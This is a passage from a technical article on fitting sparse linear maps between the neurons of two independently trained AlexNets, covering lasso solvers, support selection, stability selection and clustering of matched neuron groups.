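In every layer, the error without a penalty is higher than the error at λ = 10⁻⁴. An exact fit could not give this result on the data used for fitting, because setting λ = 0 minimizes only the error. Either the training stopped too early, or the table reports errors on held-out images, where a mild penalty can help by reducing overfitting. The paper does not specify which images it used. In the notebook, the 0.235 for conv1 is labeled "training loss", but the code reads it from the list of validation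 losses.

Overfitting is unlikely to be the main reason. Predicting a conv3 neuron requires fitting 384 weights, and each image provides 169 positions, so a few hundred images give far more data points than weights, even allowing for the similarity of neighbouring positions.

The notebook also prints the average correlation after one-to-one matching between the same two networks, which allows a direct test of whether the training finished. If each Net2 neuron is predicted from its one partner with the best weight, its R² is the correlation squared. The average of these squares is at least the square of the average correlation, so an exact fit with all inputs should reach an average R² of at least that value.

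| Layer | Average one-to-one correlation | Minimum R² from one partner | R² of mapping layer, λ = 0 | Best R² at any λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| conv2 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| conv3 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| conv4 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| conv5 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

In conv3, conv4 and conv5, the mapping layer predicted worse than a single partner would have, even though it could use every neuron of Net1. In conv5 this was true at every λ. A properly solved fit cannot do worse than a single partner, so the high errors in these layers are at least partly due to poor training of the mapping layer, and they are weak evidence about whether the two networks learned the same features.

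This also affects conv2, where the dense fit only matches the minimum error for a single partner, so an exact dense fit would very probably have been better. Li and colleagues inferred a sparse correspondence because the sparse fits predicted almost as well as the dense fit. If the dense fit was unfinished, sparsity worsens prediction more than their table suggests.

### A convex problem with a slow solver

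Six years later, *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) attributed these failures, in its description of the earlier work, to poor local minima, which are solutions that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere. Li and colleagues had only suggested that the optimization might be finding a suboptimal mapping.

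Taken literally, the explanation cannot be right for the mapping layer. The squared error of a linear prediction and the sum of the weights' absolute values are both convex (bowl-shaped) functions of the weights, so their sum is convex too. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so gradient descent can be slow to converge but cannot get stuck in a worse local minimum.

Gradient descent is slow when inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose two inputs have equal variance and a correlation of 0.98. The variance of their sum is 99 times the variance of their difference. If the learning rate is set to correct the weight on the sum in one step, the error in the weight on the difference shrinks by only about 1% per step, and 36% of it remains after 100 steps. A layer with hundreds of overlapping neurons has many combinations of inputs that vary this little.

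The rescaling probably made this worse. It divides the total variance among the neurons, so the average curvature of the error is 1/s, where s is the number of neurons. At the same learning rate, a typical direction in conv3 or conv4 therefore needs four times as many steps as one in conv1. But conv5 did much worse than conv2, which has the same number of neurons, so size isn't the whole explanation.

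Slow training would also explain why a mild L1 penalty helped everywhere. A sample log line in the notebook starts at an error of 1.016. Random starting weights would give about that value if their predictions varied as much as the targets did. Half of the error would then come from the targets and half from the unrelated predictions. In directions where the inputs hardly vary, training without a penalty leaves much of the starting weights' randomness in place. The L1 penalty pulls every weight towards zero at the same rate in every direction, so it removes this leftover randomness.

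None of this requires gradient descent. A comment in the documentation of Caffe warns that the library, and stochastic gradient descent in general, are "certainly not the best way to solve linear least squares problems". Without a penalty, the solution has a formula,

$$W = C_{AA}^{-1}\,C_{AB},$$

where $C_{AA}$ holds the correlations among the neurons of network A, and $C_{AB}$ those between A and B. (If some neurons of A are exact combinations of others, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse.) Li and colleagues had already computed both matrices for the one-to-one matching, and the largest they needed for a convolutional layer was 384 by 384.

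The lasso has no such formula in general, but its weights can be computed from the same two matrices. The usual method, coordinate descent, updates one weight at a time. It computes how strongly an input correlates with what the other inputs leave unexplained, subtracts λs as in the formula above, and sets the weight to zero if nothing remains. It cycles through the inputs until the weights stop changing. Unused inputs end up with weights of exactly zero, so the inputs used can be counted without choosing a cutoff.

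Csiszárik and colleagues used the least-squares formula both as a mapping and as the starting point for a different kind of training, which passes the mapped activations of one network through the remaining layers of the other and adjusts the mapping's weights to improve the final output. Because the later layers are nonlinear, this problem is not convex, and training can get stuck in poor local minima. They tested this on pairs of small ten-layer image classifiers, using 50 random starts and 50 least-squares starts. Most random starts ended with similar accuracy, but some got stuck, while the least-squares starts did consistently well.

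Their fix shows that a good starting point helps when training uses the network's output, and that least-squares maps between deeper layers often preserve much of a network's accuracy. We can't tell from it how many neurons it takes to predict a neuron in AlexNet's conv4, because they used other networks and measured success by accuracy.

Csiszárik and colleagues ran L1-penalized versions of both fits on the ten-layer network, with penalties from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁴, and set weights below 10⁻⁴ to zero. As printed, their objective for the direct fit uses the error's length instead of its square. The problem is still convex, but their penalty values aren't comparable with Li and colleagues' λ. For the direct fit, accuracy dropped sharply once about 80 to 90% of the weights were zero, which leaves 6 to 13 inputs per neuron in a layer with 64 neurons. The chosen mapping layers for AlexNet were much sparser,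 with about 95% zeros in conv1 and 99% in conv2. Csiszárik and colleagues concluded that two networks' neurons typically do not correspond in a simple combinatorial way, and that more complex relationships between the layers capture a good deal more.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), a study of the transformations that leave a network's function unchanged, also reports training problems. It describes L1-penalized maps trained through the later layers of the second network. Values of λ from 0.001 to 0.1 worked, but training became unstable at λ = 1, and a smaller learning rate might have prevented that.

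### What the ReLU does to a linear fit

A better solver might still leave large errors in the deeper layers, because Li and colleagues compared activations after the ReLU. In the rotated case from the previous section, R² is 1 in both directions. If the features are normally distributed, applying a ReLU lowers R² to 0.82 for one neuron of each pair and 0.57 for the other. A rotated group can therefore look as if part of each feature were missing.

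Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, found this effect in AlexNets trained from different seeds, without labels, on small images. The networks used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, followed by random noise that imitates the firing of real neurons. The researchers recorded responses to 10,000 images at the centre position of each layer, fitted linear maps on 80% of the images and tested the maps on the rest. They used ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights and so keeps all the inputs.

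In every layer, the two networks were close to linearly related before the nonlinearity. After it, linear fits were only moderately good, especially in the middle layers, but the match recovered before the next layer's nonlinearity. The team called this alternation "zippering". Predictions improved substantially when they undid the softplus in one network, applied a linear map and then reapplied the softplus. A seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns did little better, so the linear map between the values before the softplus already captured most of what could be predicted about one network from the other.

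Li and colleagues also found weak fits in the middle layers, but the two explanations are compatible. The nonlinearity cannot explain why a dense fit does worse than a single partner, since both used activations after the ReLU. It could explain much of the error that would remain after an exact fit. Unlike softplus, a ReLU cannot be undone, because it turns every negative value into zero. An easier remedy in artificial networks is to record the activations before the nonlinearity, as Csiszárik and colleagues did in their ten-layer network.

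### L1 fits since 2025

Recent L1 fits come mostly from neuroscience. Thobani and colleagues compared lasso with ridge regression for predicting one person's brain activity from another's, using scans of seven visual areas recorded while people looked at 1,000 pictures. Lasso predicted less well, whether or not they restricted the weights to positive values, and was worse at telling the areas apart. This is weak evidence about neurons in artificial networks, because each measurement in a brain scan pools the activity of many cells. Even if single cells corresponded in small groups, the pooled signals might not.

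*Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) offers a more useful precedent for comparing networks trained from different seeds. The researchers predicted recorded neurons from the units of an image model. For each neuron, they computed 200 lasso fits with penalties spanning eight orders of magnitude. They picked the fits whose number of inputs was closest to each of ten target sizes, from 5 to 1,000, and refitted each with ridge regression on only the selected inputs.

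This variant, called the relaxed lasso, avoids two of the problems with the 2015 numbers. The refit largely removes the shrinkage, so a low R² reflects the chosen inputs more than the penalty. Fixing the number of inputs also makes results more comparable between layers than using a shared λ does. Applied to two copies of a network trained from different seeds, the method would give a curve for each neuron, showing how much of its variance 5, 10 or 50 neurons from the other copy explain. The curve would level off early if the code were slightly distributed and keep rising if it were fully distributed.

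Another way to control the number of inputs is to add them one at a time. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) does this to map the features of sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds, using nonnegative orthogonal matching pursuit instead of an L1 penalty.

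## Which neurons the penalty selects, and when to trust the choice

A sparse fit predicts each neuron of network B, the target, from a short list of neurons in network A. A nonzero weight means only that a neuron helps to predict the target, given the penalty and the other neurons on the list. Other neurons might have predicted the target equally well, and a neuron with zero weight may still be related to it, so the list isn't necessarily the target's counterpart in A. How far to trust the list depends mostly on how strongly the neurons of A correlate with each other.

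### Soft thresholding

Suppose first that they do not correlate at all. Put every neuron on a scale where its variance is 1, and let ρ be the correlation between one neuron of A and the target b. The lasso minimizes half the mean squared error plus t times the sum of the absolute weights. (In the mapping layer of Li and colleagues, t was λs.) With uncorrelated inputs, this cost is a constant plus a separate term for each neuron,

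$$\tfrac{1}{2}w^2 - \rho w + t|w|,$$

so we can solve for each weight on its own. For a positive w, the slope of the term is w − ρ + t, which is zero at w = ρ − t. That weight is positive only if ρ is above t. For a negative w, the same argument gives w = ρ + t, which requires ρ to be below −t. If ρ lies between −t and t, the cost rises in both directions from zero, so the best weight is exactly 0. This is the formula from the previous section, and statisticians call it soft thresholding.

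For example, suppose four neurons have correlations of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 with b, and t is 0.3. Their weights are 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0, and R² is 0.71. If we keep only the first two neurons but remove the shrinkage, their weights are 0.8 and 0.5, and R² is 0.89. Adding the other two neurons, also without shrinkage, raises R² further to 0.94, so they carry some information about b, but too little to pass the threshold.

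In this uncorrelated case, the lasso selects exactly the neurons whose correlation with b exceeds t, so thresholding the pairwise correlations at t would select the same neurons. A joint fit is only worth doing when the inputs are correlated, but the selection is then less reliable.

### Duplicates and near-duplicates

As in the duplicated case earlier, two identical neurons of A leave the weights undetermined. If both equal b and t is 0.1, the best total weight is 0.9, and the splits (0.9, 0), (0.45, 0.45) and (0, 0.9) all have the same error and penalty. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves that this holds for identical predictors in any lasso fit. The data therefore don't determine whether the support contains the first neuron, the second or both.

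Solutions to the same lasso problem can differ in which weights are zero. They all make the same predictions and have the same total penalty, and no predictor has a positive weight in one solution and a negative weight in another. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) gives an example with 5 observations and 10 predictors in which two algorithms minimized the same objective, but one solution had four nonzero weights and the other had three.

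Exact ties should be rare in trained networks. The solution is unique if no neuron of A is an exact weighted sum of the others, as is usual when there are many more images than neurons. But a unique solution can be unstable. Suppose t is 0.3 and two neurons correlate with each other at 0.98. If one correlates with b at 0.80, the other gets zero weight unless its correlation with b is above 0.79. With a few hundred images, a gap of 0.01 can easily arise by chance, so a new set of images may reverse the choice.

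Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved a version of this. They considered two equally noisy copies of a hidden variable, along with a third predictor that matters slightly less. As the data grow and the copies become more alike, the lasso tends to select one copy and then the third predictor. Each copy is selected about half the time.

### A bias toward merged neurons

The penalty also favours a neuron that merges several features over neurons that carry them separately. Let b = f1 + f2, with the independent unit-variance features used earlier. Suppose A has one neuron for each feature and a merged neuron, (f1 + f2)/√2, which has variance 1. The two separate neurons each need a weight of 1, for an L1 norm of 2. The merged neuron needs a single weight of √2, about 1.41. Both options reproduce b exactly, so the penalty selects the merged neuron, which is the right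 choice because it is a perfect one-to-one match for b.

The choice is harder to defend when the merged neuron has some activity of its own that b lacks. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, used a predictor of this kind,

$$m = \tfrac{2}{3}f_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}f_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}e,$$

where e is independent noise with variance 1. Now the separate neurons reproduce b exactly and m does not. Yet for any t from 1/3 up to 4/3, the lasso selects m alone. (Here b keeps its variance of 2, so the threshold applies to covariances instead of correlations.) For t below 1/3, the weights are 1 − 3t on each separate neuron and 3t on m. The merged neuron therefore stays in the support at every penalty above zero, although two other neurons account for b completely.

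The noise can be much larger than in this example. If a neuron merges the two features equally, it stays in the support as long as noise makes up less than half of its variance. But the bias requires A to have both the merged neuron and the separate ones, which is more plausible in a wide layer with spare neurons.

### When the lasso finds the right neurons

Zhao and Yu derived a condition that covers this example and many others. Suppose b really is a weighted sum of a set S of neurons, plus unrelated noise. Let $C_{SS}$ hold the correlations among the neurons in S, and $C_{jS}$ the correlations between those neurons and a neuron j outside S. The irrepresentable condition is

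$$\left|\,C_{jS}\,C_{SS}^{-1}\,\operatorname{sign}(w_S)\right| < 1 \quad \text{for every } j \text{ outside } S,$$

where $w_S$ holds the true weights. In words, predict the outside neuron from the true ones by least squares, flip the sign of each resulting weight whose true counterpart in b is negative, and add them up. The total must stay between −1 and 1.

The least-squares weights for the merged neuron m are 2/3 on each of f1 and f2. When both features contribute positively to b, the total is 4/3 and the condition fails. Zhao and Yu simulated this case with 1,000 observations and a target of 2f1 + 3f2 plus noise, and the lasso selected m first and never dropped it. When they changed the target to −2f1 + 3f2, the total became 0, and a suitable penalty recovered the right two predictors.

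If the total stays below 1 by a fixed margin, the lasso's probability of finding the right support approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. If the total exceeds 1, no choice of penalty works reliably. Larger true weights don't help in that case, according to *On the sign recovery by LASSO, thresholded LASSO and thresholded Basis Pursuit* (2018). *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) notes that the condition keeps false neurons out, but selecting all the true ones also requires their weights to be large enough.

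Correlated neurons tend to violate the condition because an outside neuron may overlap a little with each of several true ones, and the overlaps add up. Zhao and Yu show that the condition always holds if every correlation is below 1/(2q − 1), where q is the number of true neurons, which gives a limit of 0.33 for two true neurons and 0.11 for five. In another simulation, they generated 100 random sets of 32 predictors, five of which made up the target. The condition failed in 67 of the sets, and where it failed by a wide margin, the lasso had little chance of finding the right five at any penalty. With 256 predictors and 32 true ones, 19.5% of random correlation matrices met the condition.

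The correlations in these simulations may not match those in a trained layer. If the neurons fall into groups that do not correlate with each other, the condition has to hold only within each group (*A Component Lasso*, 2013). Researchers can check the condition directly for any proposed support, since it depends only on the correlations within network A and the signs of the weights.

Nobody computed network B's neurons from network A's, so a "true support" can only mean a small set of neurons in A that reproduces b, exactly or nearly, and there may be several such sets. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) proves that when the condition fails, the estimated weights can still approach the true ones, even if the support is wrong. In the example, the false weight of 3t shrinks with the penalty and reaches zero only when the penalty does.

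### What other methods select

The merged neuron is a simple test of the alternatives. The table shows each one's result for b = f1 + f2 when the candidates are f1, f2 and m. These results are calculated without sampling error.

| Method | Weight on f1 | Weight on f2 | Weight on m | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, t = 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| The same, refitted by least squares | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
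| Lasso, t = 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.985 |
| The same, refitted by least squares | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Elastic net, t = 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Greedy selection, two neurons | 0.20 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| Best pair | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The **elastic net** of Zou and Hastie adds a penalty on squared weights (here, 0.05 times the sum of squares) to the L1 penalty. Splitting a weight equally between identical neurons minimizes the sum of squares, so duplicates get equal weights. For near-duplicates with correlation ρ, the weights differ by at most a multiple of √(2(1 − ρ)). This reveals groups of similar neurons where the lasso might show only one of them. But the elastic net also strengthens the bias toward the merged neuron, because spreading weight over three neurons gives a smaller penalty than concentrating it on two. Zou and Hastie also scale all the weights up afterwards to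 undo the extra shrinkage, which does not change the support.

**Nonnegative weights** make no difference in this example because all the lasso weights are already positive. They exclude fits in which large positive and negative contributions cancel, which makes sense if neurons carry nonnegative features that can only add up. In a rotated group, they make the fit worse. If A's neurons are (f1 + f2)/√2 and (f1 − f2)/√2, recovering f2 requires subtracting the second from the first. A nonnegative fit can use only the first neuron, and R² falls from 1 to 0.5.

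**Greedy selection** adds neurons one at a time. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks the neuron that correlates most with the current residual, then refits all the selected weights by least squares. Forward stepwise selection picks the neuron that would reduce the error most after the refit. In this example, both methods pick m first because its correlation with b is 0.94, while f1 and f2 each correlate with b at only 0.71. The second step adds either f1 or f2, which are tied, so a search that stops at two neurons misses the perfect fit from f1 and f2 together. A third step would add the other one and reduce the weight on m to zero.

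Trying every subset avoids this mistake. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) describes solvers that can handle hundreds or even thousands of predictors. For very small supports, a plain search is enough, because a layer of 384 neurons has 73,536 pairs and about 9.4 million triples, and R² for each can be computed from the correlation matrices alone.

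In their simulations, best subset selection generally predicted better when the signal was strong relative to the noise, and the lasso predicted better when it was weak. Forward stepwise selection performed much like best subset selection. They did not test matching pursuit but expected it to behave similarly. The overall winner was the **relaxed lasso**, which mixes the lasso weights with a least-squares refit on the same support:

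$$w = \gamma\, w_{\text{lasso}} + (1-\gamma)\, w_{\text{refit}}.$$

The relaxed lasso is the ordinary lasso at γ = 1 and the pure refit at γ = 0. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) still uses it as a main benchmark. However, Hastie and colleagues ranked the methods by prediction error, and a model can predict well without having the right support. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) notes that the relaxed lasso inherits its support from the lasso, including any mistakes.

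In the table, refitting after the lasso with t = 0.4 improves R² but cannot bring back f1 and f2. After the milder penalty, refitting reduces the weight on m to zero, showing that m is unnecessary. It is therefore sensible to select too many neurons with a weak penalty, then search for the best subset among them. Zhao and Yu report that a two-stage method of this kind consistently found the right model in their simulations. It also helps to remove each selected neuron in turn and refit. If R² hardly falls, the other neurons can replace the removed one.

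### Resampling, held-out images and baselines

None of these methods shows whether the same neurons would be selected on a new set of images. Stability selection (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) tests this by running the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeping the neurons selected in a large share of the runs. With convolutional networks, the data should be split by image, since positions within one image are not independent.

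The method comes with a bound on the expected number of false selections,

$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p},$$

where p is the number of predictors, q is the average number selected per run and π is the required share of runs. For 256 neurons, with five selected per run and π = 0.9, this gives at most 0.12 false selections for each target neuron, or about 31 over a layer of 256 targets. The bound assumes that the irrelevant predictors are statistically interchangeable. Neurons aren't, so the figure is only a rough guide.

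If ten near-duplicate neurons represent a feature equally well and each run selects only one of them, each appears in about a tenth of the runs and none passes the cutoff. Faletto and Bien simulated 200 observations with ten copies that correlated at 0.9 with a hidden variable, ten weaker predictors and 80 irrelevant ones. Many of the weaker predictors were selected more often than the copies, although any one of the copies would have predicted better. They propose grouping correlated predictors beforehand and counting how often a run selects at least one member of the group. When comparing two seeds, this would mean reporting that a neuron in B depends on a group of similar neurons in A, without claiming to know which one.

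Resampling does not remove the bias toward merged neurons, because that bias is the same in every half of the data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's randomized lasso, which also varies the penalty on each predictor at random from run to run, can remove it. With a weak penalty in the example above, f1 and f2 then appear in every run, but m appears only when its penalty is less than two-thirds of the penalties on f1 and f2 combined. They proved that this version can find the right support even when the irrepresentable condition fails.

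Scoring the fit on held-out images guards against overfitting, but it is a poor way to decide how many neurons belong in the support. *Relaxed Lasso* (2007), which introduced the two-stage method, warns that choosing the penalty by cross-validation selects many noise variables. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found this in data on vitamin production in bacteria, with 115 samples and 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that these genes had no real relation to the outcome. The model with the best cross-validated prediction still included 14 of the shuffled genes.

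The same shuffle gives a baseline for neurons if the images are reordered for network A but not for B, with one order for all of A's neurons to preserve their correlations with each other. Any neurons the lasso then selects are selected by chance. With many images, though, almost any real relation would beat this baseline, including one that comes only from shared responses to brightness or edges. Using an untrained network's neurons to fit the same targets is a harder test, because they respond to the images too. Only the improvement over that fit is evidence that training produced the correspondence.

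### Support size and prediction in visual cortex

*Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity* (Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli, 2026) combined a relaxed lasso with held-out scoring and an untrained baseline to test whether models that predict brain recordings equally well do so with equally few units. The recordings came from macaque visual cortex and included 102 V1 neurons and 103 V2 neurons responding to 450 images of synthetic textures and matched noise. They also included 211 V4 neurons responding to 480 natural images that had been turned into textures to varying degrees.

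Yerxa and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet without labels, one layer at a time, on short synthetic videos. They compared it with a standard AlexNet, one trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input, and one with random weights. For each recorded neuron, they selected and refitted units with the relaxed-lasso procedure from the previous section, using ten target sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 5 to 1,000. They then correlated the predictions with the recorded responses on held-out images.

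They repeated the whole procedure on ten splits of the images for V1 and V2 and five for V4, then took the median over neurons and the average over splits. They selected the units again from each training set, so the held-out images did not influence the selection.

In V1, a regression on all the units showed only a modest advantage for the standard AlexNet over an untrained network with random weights. With few units, the trained models were generally further ahead, and the random network narrowed the gap only with hundreds of units. A dense fit can combine many unspecific responses into a prediction, so it overrates an untrained network. In V2, the models differed mainly in how much their few most predictive units explained, and adding more units improved the predictions at about the same rate in each model.

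The largest supports are harder to interpret. As Zou and Hastie and Tibshirani point out, a lasso solution need not have more nonzero weights than there are observations. The training sets had about 405 images for V1 and V2 and 384 for V4. A standard lasso solution therefore could not reach the two largest target sizes, 555 and 1,000, and the closest fits probably used at most about 400 units.

The small supports do not reliably identify particular units either. Yerxa and colleagues counted every position of every channel as a separate unit, which gives tens of thousands of candidates in the first stage, many with overlapping views of the image. If the fit selects five units in one split, it could easily select their neighbours in another. This hardly affects the curves, because near-duplicates predict about equally well, but it would matter for listing corresponding neurons. Identifying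 units is easier when comparing two seeds, because a convolutional layer has only a few hundred channels and both networks can process as many images as the fit requires.

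## Turning pairwise weights into matched groups

A sparse fit gives each neuron of the second network its own list of predictors in the first. If a1 and a2 together predict b1, it is still unclear whether they also predict b2, or whether b1 and b2 together predict a1. Linking every neuron to its predictors and treating each connected set as a group would probably put nearly the whole layer in one group when there are 4.7 predictors per neuron, as in conv1. If the links were random, about 99% of the neurons would be connected. Li and colleagues tried two ways of dividing the neurons more finely, one based on the fitted weights and one based on correlations.

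### Merging neurons by average weight

The first procedure places the fitted weights $W$ in a larger matrix that has a row and a column for every neuron of both networks:

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} I & W \\ W^{\top} & I \end{bmatrix}.$$

The identity blocks $I$ have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so two neurons of the same network always have a weight of zero between them. A standard method, hierarchical agglomerative clustering, then builds groups from the bottom up:

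1. Merge the two neurons with the largest weight between them into a cluster.
2. For every two clusters, average the weights over all pairs of neurons with one member in each. A single neuron counts as a cluster.
3. Merge the two clusters with the largest average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only one cluster is left.

For conv1, with 96 neurons per network, this takes 191 merges. The result is a tree with the neurons as its leaves, and any branch of the tree is a possible group.

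Most of the smallest clusters in conv1 contained one neuron from each network. The method almost guarantees this, because the weight between two neurons in the same network starts at zero, so pairs from different networks with any positive weight merge first. The larger branches are more informative. Li and colleagues show two that each contain four neurons from Net1 and four from Net2, and describe each as a four-dimensional subspace that both sets of neurons span.

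The weights alone do not establish that. The average conv1 neuron had 4.7 predictors, so four Net1 neurons will often leave out part of what the fit used. The four might also be near-duplicates that span little more than one dimension. One could check directly by predicting each of the eight neurons from the four on the other side, without a penalty, and measuring how many dimensions each set of four spans.

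The averaging can also split a group that belongs together. In the rotated pair from earlier, the neurons (f1 + f2)/√2 and (f1 − f2)/√2 in one network correspond to f1 and f2 in the other. All four weights have a size of 0.71, but the one between (f1 − f2)/√2 and f2 is negative. As Li and colleagues describe it, the algorithm merges the pair with the largest weight, so a negative weight counts against a merge. Three of the four neurons merge early. The last one's weights to the other three are 0.71, −0.71 and 0, which average to zero, so it joins no sooner than an unrelated neuron would. With absolute values, the algorithm would first form two pairs at 0.71 and then join them at 0.35. The second value is half the first because half of the weights being averaged are between neurons in the same network, and those are 0.

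### What the transpose leaves out

The lower left block of $M$ is the transpose of $W$, not a separately fitted map from Net2 back to Net1. As the merged case showed, we can't tell from the transpose how well Net2 predicts Net1. The transpose can even be a very bad predictor. Suppose Net1 has one neuron for a feature and Net2 has two exact copies of it. The Net1 neuron predicts each copy with a weight of 1. Used in the other direction, these weights add the two copies together and predict twice the correct value, which gives an R² of 0. A fitted return map would give the copies weights that sum to 1 and predict perfectly.

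The groups also depend on which network's neurons are used as predictors. If the two copies are in Net1 instead and differ slightly, the lasso may use only one of them. The other then has no weights, and the tree places it among the neurons whose features are missing from Net2. Fitting a map in each direction and averaging the sizes of the weights would bring it back into the group. Because the clustering needs a single number for each pair of neurons, the R² values for the two directions would still have to be reported separately for each group.

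### Clustering the correlations

The second procedure, spectral clustering, starts from the correlations between all pairs of neurons, both within each network and across the two, instead of the fitted weights. Li and colleagues treated the neurons as points in a graph and linked two of them if their correlation exceeded a threshold, which was 0.2 for the conv2 clusters they show. The strength of each link, $w_{jk}$, is the correlation.

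The next step is to give the neurons coordinates such that strongly linked neurons lie close together. The Laplacian matrix $L$ makes this possible. Its diagonal holds each neuron's total link strength, and its other entries are the negatives of the individual link strengths. If neuron $j$ has the coordinate $x_j$, then

$$x^{\top} L\, x = \sum_{j<k} w_{jk}\,(x_j - x_k)^2.$$

This sum is small when strongly linked neurons have similar coordinates. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues minimize it among orthogonal vectors of fixed length. The first k eigenvectors give each neuron k coordinates, which the k-means algorithm uses to divide the neurons into k clusters. If the graph consisted of k separate pieces, the first k eigenvalues would be zero and all neurons in the same piece would have identical coordinates.

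Li and colleagues used k = 40 for conv1 and k = 100 for the other convolutional layers. K-means starts from random centres and left some clusters much larger than others, so they ran it again on any cluster above a size limit, which was about 13 neurons in conv2.

| Layer | Neurons in both networks | k | Final clusters | Neurons per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 192 | 40 | 43 | 4.5 |
| conv2 | 512 | 100 | 113 | 4.5 |
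| conv3 | 768 | 100 | 130 | 5.9 |
| conv4 | 768 | 100 | 155 | 5.0 |
| conv5 | 512 | 100 | 131 | 3.9 |

The average cluster size mostly reflects k and the size limit, so it is not evidence that features typically occupy four or five neurons. In conv1, several clusters contained neurons from both networks that respond to edges at the same angle, and others contained detectors for patches of one colour. In conv2, one cluster contained three neurons from Net1 and three from Net2 that respond to red and magenta objects.

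The unequal group for green objects was also in conv2, with neurons 89, 90, 134 and 226 in Net1 and neurons 2, 39 and 83 in Net2. The clustering doesn't show whether Net1 has an extra copy of something or covers an extra dimension. Predicting the four Net1 neurons from the three Net2 neurons could help distinguish these cases, although the difference in R² may be small. If the four neurons have equal variance and all correlate with each other at ρ, the ceiling from Kutluozen and colleagues limits the average R² from three predictors to (3 + ρ)/4. At ρ = 0.5, the average R² could be as high as 0.875 even if the fourth neuron adds a dimension that Net2 lacks completely.

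Some clusters contained neurons from only one network. Li and colleagues ranked the clusters by similarity between the networks and plotted only the top 100 for conv3 to conv5, describing the rest as having no such similarity. If every omitted cluster contained neurons from only one network, there were at least 30 such clusters out of 130 in conv3, 55 out of 155 in conv4 and 31 out of 131 in conv5. Conv4 was also the layer where one-to-one matching did worst. These clusters may represent features that the other network lacks, but they could also arise because k-means puts every neuron in exactly one cluster. For example, two similar neurons in Net1 may form their own cluster while their counterpart in Net2 goes to a different one.

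### Why correlations can miss a rotated group

When one group of n neurons is a rotation of another, with weights of equal size, each neuron is an exact weighted sum of the other group's neurons but correlates with each of them at only 1/√n or −1/√n. At n = 25 these correlations are 0.2 in size, so a threshold of 0.2 removes every link.

Smaller groups keep some links but still look weak. The table compares two possible groups, each with four neurons per network. The first is an even rotation whose neurons don't correlate within either network. In the second, half of each neuron's variance comes from a response that all eight neurons share, for example to brightness, and the other half is unique to that neuron.

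| | Even rotation | Shared response |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each correlation between the networks | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlations within each network | 0 | 0.5 |
| Links above the threshold, out of 28 pairs | at most 12 | 28 |
| Average correlation between the networks | at most 0.25 | 0.5 |
| R² for each neuron from the other network's four | 1 | 0.4 |

Spectral clustering favours the second group, which has more than twice as many links. Li and colleagues scored their clusters by average correlation, which also ranks the second group higher, although its neurons predict each other much less well. This score also cannot show a difference between the two directions, because correlation is symmetric. Li and colleagues present the correlation clusters as evidence of many-to-many correspondence. The clusters are good evidence that the two networks have similar neurons in unequal numbers, as with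 the green objects, but much weaker evidence that both networks span the same subspaces along different axes.

### Choosing neurons on both sides at once

A method that selects neurons in both networks together would not need a separate grouping step. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of network A's neurons and a weighted sum of network B's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible. Ordinary CCA gives nearly every neuron some weight. Sparse CCA gives weight to only a limited number of neurons on each side. This sparsity makes it popular in genetics, where, as *Sparse canonical correlation analysis for identifying, connecting and completing gene-expression networks* describes, researchers want to extract groups of variables that capture features common to two sets.

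Wiesel, Kliger and Hero (2008), in *A greedy approach to sparse canonical correlation analysis*, define the problem as

$$\max_{u,v}\ \frac{u^{\top} C_{AB}\, v}{\sqrt{u^{\top} C_{AA}\, u}\ \sqrt{v^{\top} C_{BB}\, v}},$$

where u has at most $k_A$ nonzero weights and v at most $k_B$. As before, the matrices $C$ hold the correlations within and between the networks. If $k_B$ is 1, the square of the result is the R² of the best prediction of any single neuron in B from $k_A$ neurons in A. Sparse CCA therefore extends the best-subset search of the previous section to weighted sums on both sides.

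In *Sparse Canonical Correlation Analysis*, Hardoon and Shawe-Taylor (2009) minimize the squared difference between the two weighted sums plus an L1 penalty on each side, which they call a "double-barreled" lasso. They fix one weight on one side at 1, because otherwise setting all the weights to zero would make the difference zero. They compared words in one language with documents in another, but the same method would work for neurons. One could fix the weight of b1 at 1 and let the fit add other neurons of B wherever that makes the sum easier to predict from A. If it adds none, the result is an ordinary lasso prediction of b1.

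Wiesel and colleagues criticize such penalties because the number of selected variables depends on the penalty in a highly nonlinear way. Their method starts with the most correlated pair of variables. It then adds one variable at a time, on whichever side the addition raises the correlation more, until both sides reach their chosen sizes.

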